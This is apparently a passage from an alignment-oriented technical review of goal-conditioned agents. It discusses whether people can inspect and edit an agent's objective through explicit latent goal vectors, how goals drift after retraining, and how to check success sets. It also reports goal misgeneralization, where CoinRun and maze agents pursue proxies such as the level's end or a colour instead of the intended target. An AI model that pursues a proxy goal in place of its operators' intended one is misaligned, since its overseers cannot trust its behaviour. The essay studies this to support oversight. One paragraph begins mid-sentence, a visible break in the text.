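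Their encoder might work poorly because it combines general-purpose visual features, with no training that ties distance to progress. Such encoders gave poor rewards in Ma and colleagues' kitchen tasks. However, those tasks required the distance to rank states far from the goal. The reference bank is initially used to judge only the end of each attempt, where small differences matter more, such as the gap between the cube and the bottom of the container.

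## Can a person read or change the objective through the goal vector?

The goal-conditioned agents described so far store their goals in a place their designers know. For example, LeWM's planner aims for a list of 192 numbers. In an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, training spreads whatever the agent pursues across its network's weights, and changing it usually requires retraining. It therefore seems that a person could inspect an explicit goal before the agent acts and replace it if it is wrong.

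### The case for explicit goals

LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture for autonomous agents in which a separate cost module holds the objective. A world model predicts future states, the cost module gives each state a number, and the planner tries to keep that number low. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The first is an *intrinsic cost*, which engineers hard-wire and training can't alter. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimise this cost over the long run. The second is a *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

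Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, wants to find a goal input in systems that nobody built with one. He assumes that a trained system contains a general search process that can work toward different targets, and that its internal concepts match concepts people use. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, a person would find the search process and the system's concept for the intended target, then set that concept as the search's input. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the "inner alignment" problem, in which training on the right objective still produces a system that pursues another one. People would still have to decide which target to choose, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

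In a planner like LeWM's, most of this is already done, because programmers wrote the search themselves and its target is a variable in the code. They still have to express the intended target in the system's internal language, which Wentworth expects to be more like writing than like picking from a list of existing concepts. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a reply to this kind of proposal, objects that the internal concept may be very fuzzy even if it exists. It is about concepts such as human values, but a picture of a folded towel has a milder version of the same problem, since the learned distance determines how badly folded a towel can be and still count as folded.

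### The same goal in different coordinates

Shifting every latent by the same amount leaves the goal unchanged, and so does any stretch or rotation if the distance changes to match. Take RIG's weighted distance and multiply every latent, including the goal, by an invertible matrix $M$. If the weight matrix changes at the same time from $A$ to $M^{-\top} A M^{-1}$, the squared distance becomes

$$(z - z_g)^\top M^\top \left(M^{-\top} A M^{-1}\right) M\,(z - z_g) = (z - z_g)^\top A\,(z - z_g)$$

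so every distance stays the same, and so does every success set.

Suppose positions are measured from a corner of the table, and the goal is a gripper at 4 cm and a block at 20 cm. The gripper encoder, which shrinks block positions tenfold, gives the latent goal $(4, 2)$. The block encoder gives $(0.4, 20)$. The matrix $M$ with diagonal entries 0.1 and 10 turns the first encoder's latents into the second's. With the block encoder, the goal vector is $(0.4, 20)$ whatever the distance weights are, but the objective depends on them. If the weights change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 0.01, the robot has exactly the same goal as before, because a gripper 2 cm off is still at distance 2 and a block 10 cm off is still at distance 1. If the weights stay at 1 and 1, these distances become 0.2 and 10, so the gripper error now falls within a threshold of 1.5 and the block error falls outside it, the reverse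 of before.

In LeWM, rotating all the latents together doesn't have to change the training loss. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, and it doesn't alter the round distribution that SIGReg pushes the latents toward. The prediction error also stays the same if the predictor rotates its outputs to match. Two training runs could therefore learn the same distances between scenes but represent each scene with different numbers. A high value in the 17th position may mean something in one model, but there is no reason to expect it to mean the same in another.

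### What happens to a stored goal after retraining

Suppose someone saves the goal vector $(4, 2)$, and an update then replaces the gripper encoder with the block encoder. The saved vector now describes a gripper at 40 cm and a block at 2 cm. Encoding the original goal image again gives $(0.4, 20)$, which represents the original positions under the new encoder. But plain Euclidean distance now tolerates gripper errors instead of block errors, so the success set is still different. Restoring the old goal requires both the new vector and new weights in the distance.

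For a neural network, even that isn't generally possible, because an update changes the latent space in ways that no single matrix can describe. The practical fallback is to keep the goal image and a set of states that a person has labelled as successes or failures, and to test the new encoder and distance on them after every update.

RIG's published pseudocode contains a mild case of drift. The robot stores each move with the latent goal it was pursuing, and the VAE trains further every few episodes. When the robot later learns from a stored move, it encodes the images with the current VAE, but about half the time it keeps the stored goal vector, which may come from an older VAE. When it does, the reward measures the distance between points from two different encoders. This evidently did no great harm, since Nair and colleagues found that the further training improved performance. Storing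 goal images instead of vectors would avoid the mismatch for goals that have an image, but many of RIG's goals are random latent points without one.

The distance can drift even when the encoder stays fixed. For example, LEXA learns its temporal distance from its policy's imagined trajectories, so the distance changes as the policy does. What a hard-wired cost rewards can also drift if its inputs are learned. In LeCun's design, the cost applies to states predicted by the world model, so the same formula can start to reward something else if the model changes how it represents those states. Wentworth expects a similar problem in his own proposal. He thinks people would have to reset the target repeatedly during training, and that the target may stop working if the system's way of describing the world shifts.

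### Checking what the distance accepts

A person can't read the goal from the vector's numbers, so they have to look at states. The most direct check is to decode the latent goal into a picture. RIG's VAE comes with a decoder, and researchers can train one for most encoders. A decoded picture can expose a gross mistake, such as the wrong object or a goal saved from an older encoder, but it can't show how much each part of the picture matters. Perfect decoders for the gripper encoder and the block encoder would return the same picture, even though different failures are acceptable under the two goals. A decoder can also fill in details that the latent goal lacks. If every mug in the training images was blue, the decoder will probably show a blue mug even when the encoder ignores colour.

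A person learns more by sorting recorded states by their distance from the goal and looking at both ends of the accepted range. The nearest states show whether the goal point itself makes sense. The farthest accepted states show which errors still fall within the accepted distance, and with the gripper encoder they would include a block 15 cm from its mark. If a planner has no threshold, a person can instead look at pairs of failures and judge whether the distance ranks them correctly.

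This check covers only recorded states, and demonstrations rarely include a dropped cup. If 300 accepted states drawn at random all look right, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted recorded states are wrong. But an agent that optimises the distance doesn't reach accepted states at random, so it may end in a wrong one far more than 1% of the time.

A cost map, like the ones for Two-Room, doesn't depend on recordings because it can use rendered images of states that nobody visited. That is feasible for a dot in two rooms, but for Cube, trying ten values for each of the nine state variables in SCALE's list would take a billion images. For the tasks with more variables, You and colleagues instead plotted latent cost against a physical distance computed from the simulator's state. The median cost rose with distance over a short range and then levelled off. The plots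 show the median and the middle 80% of costs at each distance, which is enough to see the trend, but a small group of states with misleadingly low costs could fall outside that band.

Hu and colleagues summarize how well latent distances match state distances with a single correlation, which is convenient for comparing encoders and catching a bad update. But rare states hardly affect an average, so the correlation can be high even when the success set contains a disastrous state. A low correlation doesn't prove that the success set is wrong, either. In Two-Room, the ordering near the goal is reliable despite a low correlation. The correlation also can't detect errors in a variable left out of the comparison, such as the cube's orientation.

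The remaining check is to search for states that are close to the goal by the learned distance but that a person would reject. An optimiser runs on the distance, as the agent will, and a person judges the results. In the experiment with LIV and the two cubes, such a search would quickly have found the blue cube on the block. The search should run in a simulator or on real attempts, because a free search over pixels may find only patterns that no camera would record. It should also use at least as much optimisation as the agent will have. Even then, finding nothing is weak evidence that no such states exist, since a stronger search may succeed. The person also can't reject a state for a fault that the camera doesn't show.

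### Editing the goal

Suppose a check finds a problem, and the user wants to change the objective without retraining the encoder. The table shows how different edits affect the gripper encoder's original goal. Positions are again errors in centimetres, with the latent goal at $(0, 0)$ and a threshold of 1.5. The gripper is 2 cm off in state A, and the block is 10 cm off in state B.

| Edit | Largest gripper error accepted | Largest block error accepted | A | B |
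|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 15 | failure | success |
| Move the latent goal to (0, 1) | 1.5 | 15, measured from a mark 10 cm away | failure | success |
| Lower the threshold to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | failure | failure |
| Multiply the block's weight by 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | failure | failure |
| Accept A's encoding as a second goal | 1.5 from either gripper position | 15 | success | success |

Moving the goal point changes where the robot puts things but not which errors it ignores, at least with a simple encoder like this one. Changing the threshold grows or shrinks the set without changing its proportions, so a user who needs the block within 1 cm must also require the gripper to be within a millimetre. Changing the threshold also has no effect on an agent that uses the distance as a dense reward or planning cost.

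Reweighting is the edit that fixes the complaint. It changes which failures the agent prefers as well as which states pass. But it can't restore a detail the encoder dropped, and it magnifies prediction errors along with real differences. With a weight of 100, an error in the predicted block coordinate counts ten times as much in the distance.

In the toy example, anyone can see which direction to reweight. In LeWM's 192 dimensions, someone first has to find it, for example by fitting a linear readout $W$ that recovers the position from the latent. Setting $A = W^\top W$ then turns the latent distance into the distance between decoded positions, because

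$$(z - z_g)^\top W^\top W (z - z_g) = \lVert W z - W z_g \rVert^2$$

Singh's planner for Two-Room, which compared decoded positions, in effect used such a weight matrix. This matrix gives a weight of zero to everything outside the readout. That was fine for a dot in two rooms, but a robot in a kitchen could knock things over on the way to its goal position and receive no penalty, even if the final image showed them knocked over.

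### Distributions as goals

The last row of the table accepts two points, and a user may want to accept many more. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, replace the goal point by a probability distribution $p_g$ over states. The policy receives the distribution's parameters as its goal input, and its reward is $\log p_g(s)$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this is, up to a constant,

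$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ plays the same role as RIG's weight matrix $A$, but it is part of the goal, so a user can in principle use the same policy with an objective that emphasizes the block on one occasion and the gripper on another. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that any reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state can be expressed this way, with $p_g(s) \propto e^{r(s)}$. A given family of distributions, such as Gaussians, covers only some of these rewards.

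The entries off the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$ can express relations between objects. Suppose a robot should put a toy in a box, wherever the box happens to be. Let $o$ and $b$ be their positions along a table. With 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(o^2 - 2ob + b^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(o - b)^2$$

which is zero whenever the toy is at the box. (A proper Gaussian needs slightly larger diagonal entries, which add a faint preference for one location.) No choice of separate weights for $o$ and $b$ can do this. If the goal point is $(0, 0)$, making $(10, 10)$ free of penalty requires both weights to be zero, and then every state is free.

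For state readings, a person might set these numbers by hand. Nasiriany and colleagues say this takes insight from the user and can be laborious or "practically impossible" in a VAE's latent space, so they fit the distribution to 30 to 50 examples of success. Whatever varied across the examples gets a small weight. For Gaussians over state readings, they also set every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ smaller than 0.25 to zero, so a variable unrelated to the others drops out of the goal once its variance exceeds 4. Whether it drops out therefore depends on its units.

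A mixture of several Gaussians can represent successes in different places, such as the two ends of the shelf, whereas a single Gaussian would score the middle highest. The fitted mixture also favors places that appear more often in the examples. If 40 of 50 examples have the object at the left end and 10 at the right, with the same spread at both ends, the left end gets $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ more reward at each step. A user who meant "either end will do" should check the mixture's weights.

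Nasiriany and colleagues tested three kinds of goal distribution. They used a Gaussian for putting a red object in a box while ignoring three other objects, a mixture distribution for moving an object to any one of four places, and a latent distribution for moving a robot's hand while ignoring visual distractions. The agents often performed as well as agents trained on the true reward. In each test the agents were trained for only one task, so the results don't show that a user can edit the goal after training.

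A further experiment comes closer to that. The robot had to arrange several objects, one at a time, and each final arrangement was new. For each object, Nasiriany and colleagues fitted a joint Gaussian to pairs of states, one with that object in place and one with the whole arrangement finished. Conditioning on a new arrangement $s_f$ gives the goal distribution for that object, with mean and covariance

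$$\bar\mu = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(s_f - \mu_2), \qquad \bar\Sigma = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

The agents did well, and Nasiriany and colleagues conclude that the policy generalises to new goal distributions. But only the mean depends on $s_f$. The covariance for each object is the same in every episode, so the policy had already trained with it. The experiment is therefore evidence that a user can move the goal and switch between familiar sets of weights, but it doesn't test weights that the policy had never seen.

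### Planners and policies after an edit

A planner computes the distance each time it compares plans, so an edit to the distance takes effect the next time it plans. The clearest example is the Neighborhood Graph Cost, where replacing the cost alone changed where agents went in Two-Room.

A trained policy doesn't compute the distance. RIG's policy takes the current latent and the latent goal as inputs, and the weight matrix appears only in the reward used to train it. If someone changes the matrix after training, the robot moves as before. In the toy example, a robot that has learned to fix the gripper first when time is short will keep doing so, and only its score will change. DisCo RL avoids this by making the weights an input during training, but the policy must then have learned how to use them.

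Many designs combine a planner with a policy. LeCun's slides describe a planner that finds good actions and a policy that learns to imitate them. Once trained, the policy can act alone or supply starting plans to the planner. If someone then edits the cost, the planner uses the new version at once, while the policy still supplies plans that suited the old one. The critic is also out of date, since it learned to predict the old costs.

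Commenters on Wentworth's post mainly disagreed about how much this matters. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a system might compare ten plans, or even a million, but that most of its behaviour would depend on how it came up with them. If none of the ten plans moves the block, even a planner with the right distance will leave it where it is.

Wentworth answered that a system can have general methods for generating such shortcuts. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a rough guide between any two points, whatever the goal. Two-Room shows that this works only if the search treats straight-line distance as an estimate and not as the quantity to minimise. Shah accepted that retargeting could work for a system that calls a general search routine on one subproblem after another, but he expected real systems to be more specialised.

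Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone could set its search to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its rules for recognising winning moves would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. So an edited agent may pursue the right goal badly. I think this is a real drawback for the agents covered here, but a visible one.

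because the distance to the new goal stays large, and anyone who measures it will notice.

*Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) also addresses the problem that different rewards need different optimal policies. Its method learns from recordings which outcomes can follow from a state, and trains a policy to bring about a chosen outcome. A new reward changes which outcome the agent should choose, but the agent doesn't have to relearn how to reach it. The method provably converges to the best policy "in the data", so an edit can only select among outcomes that the recordings support.

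### When a policy ignores its goal

A policy can also fail to follow a goal that nobody has edited. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, which was 10, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

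This is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays capable in a new environment but acts as if it were optimising a different reward. This requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another objective that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. The reward function was correct throughout and gave nothing to an agent that ran past the coin.

These agents had no goal input, but the same thing could happen to an agent that does. Suppose the goal image in every training episode shows the block at the right edge of the table. A policy that always pushes right earns full reward without using the latent goal. If a user later supplies an image with the block on the left, the robot will still push right, even if the encoder represents the image perfectly and the distance defines the correct success set.

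Computing the distance at the state where the agent stops can distinguish this from a wrong success set. If the distance is small enough to count as success but a person would reject the state, the success set is wrong. If the distance is large and the agent has gone competently somewhere else, the policy is more likely at fault, although a planner can show the same symptom when its cost function is misleading far from the goal. A second test keeps the starting state fixed and swaps the goal. If the policy's actions never change, it isn't using the goal input. Even if they do change, the policy may be responding to the wrong feature of the goal.

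Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments show how such a feature can mislead. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape. The training reward couldn't determine which was intended, because the colour and shape had always appeared together.

Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it beat a baseline by 3.63% but still ran past the coin. It may have beaten the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

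Reading the objective from another part of the agent isn't reliable either. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location, while the policy had learned to move in a direction. Someone who inferred the objective from the critic would have misjudged what the policy would do.

More varied training helps. Agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find coins anywhere when training spread them over just the rightmost fifth of each level. The maze agents needed more variation. They kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese they were trained to reach had appeared across quite a large region.

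A planner that computes its cost at run time can't ignore the latent goal in this way, since every comparison uses the goal. But the same gap in the data can affect its encoder. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the encoder may represent "coin" and "end of the level" by the same feature, and would then encode a goal image with the coin in the middle misleadingly. The planner would work correctly but pursue the wrong success set. Varied training data are again the likely remedy.
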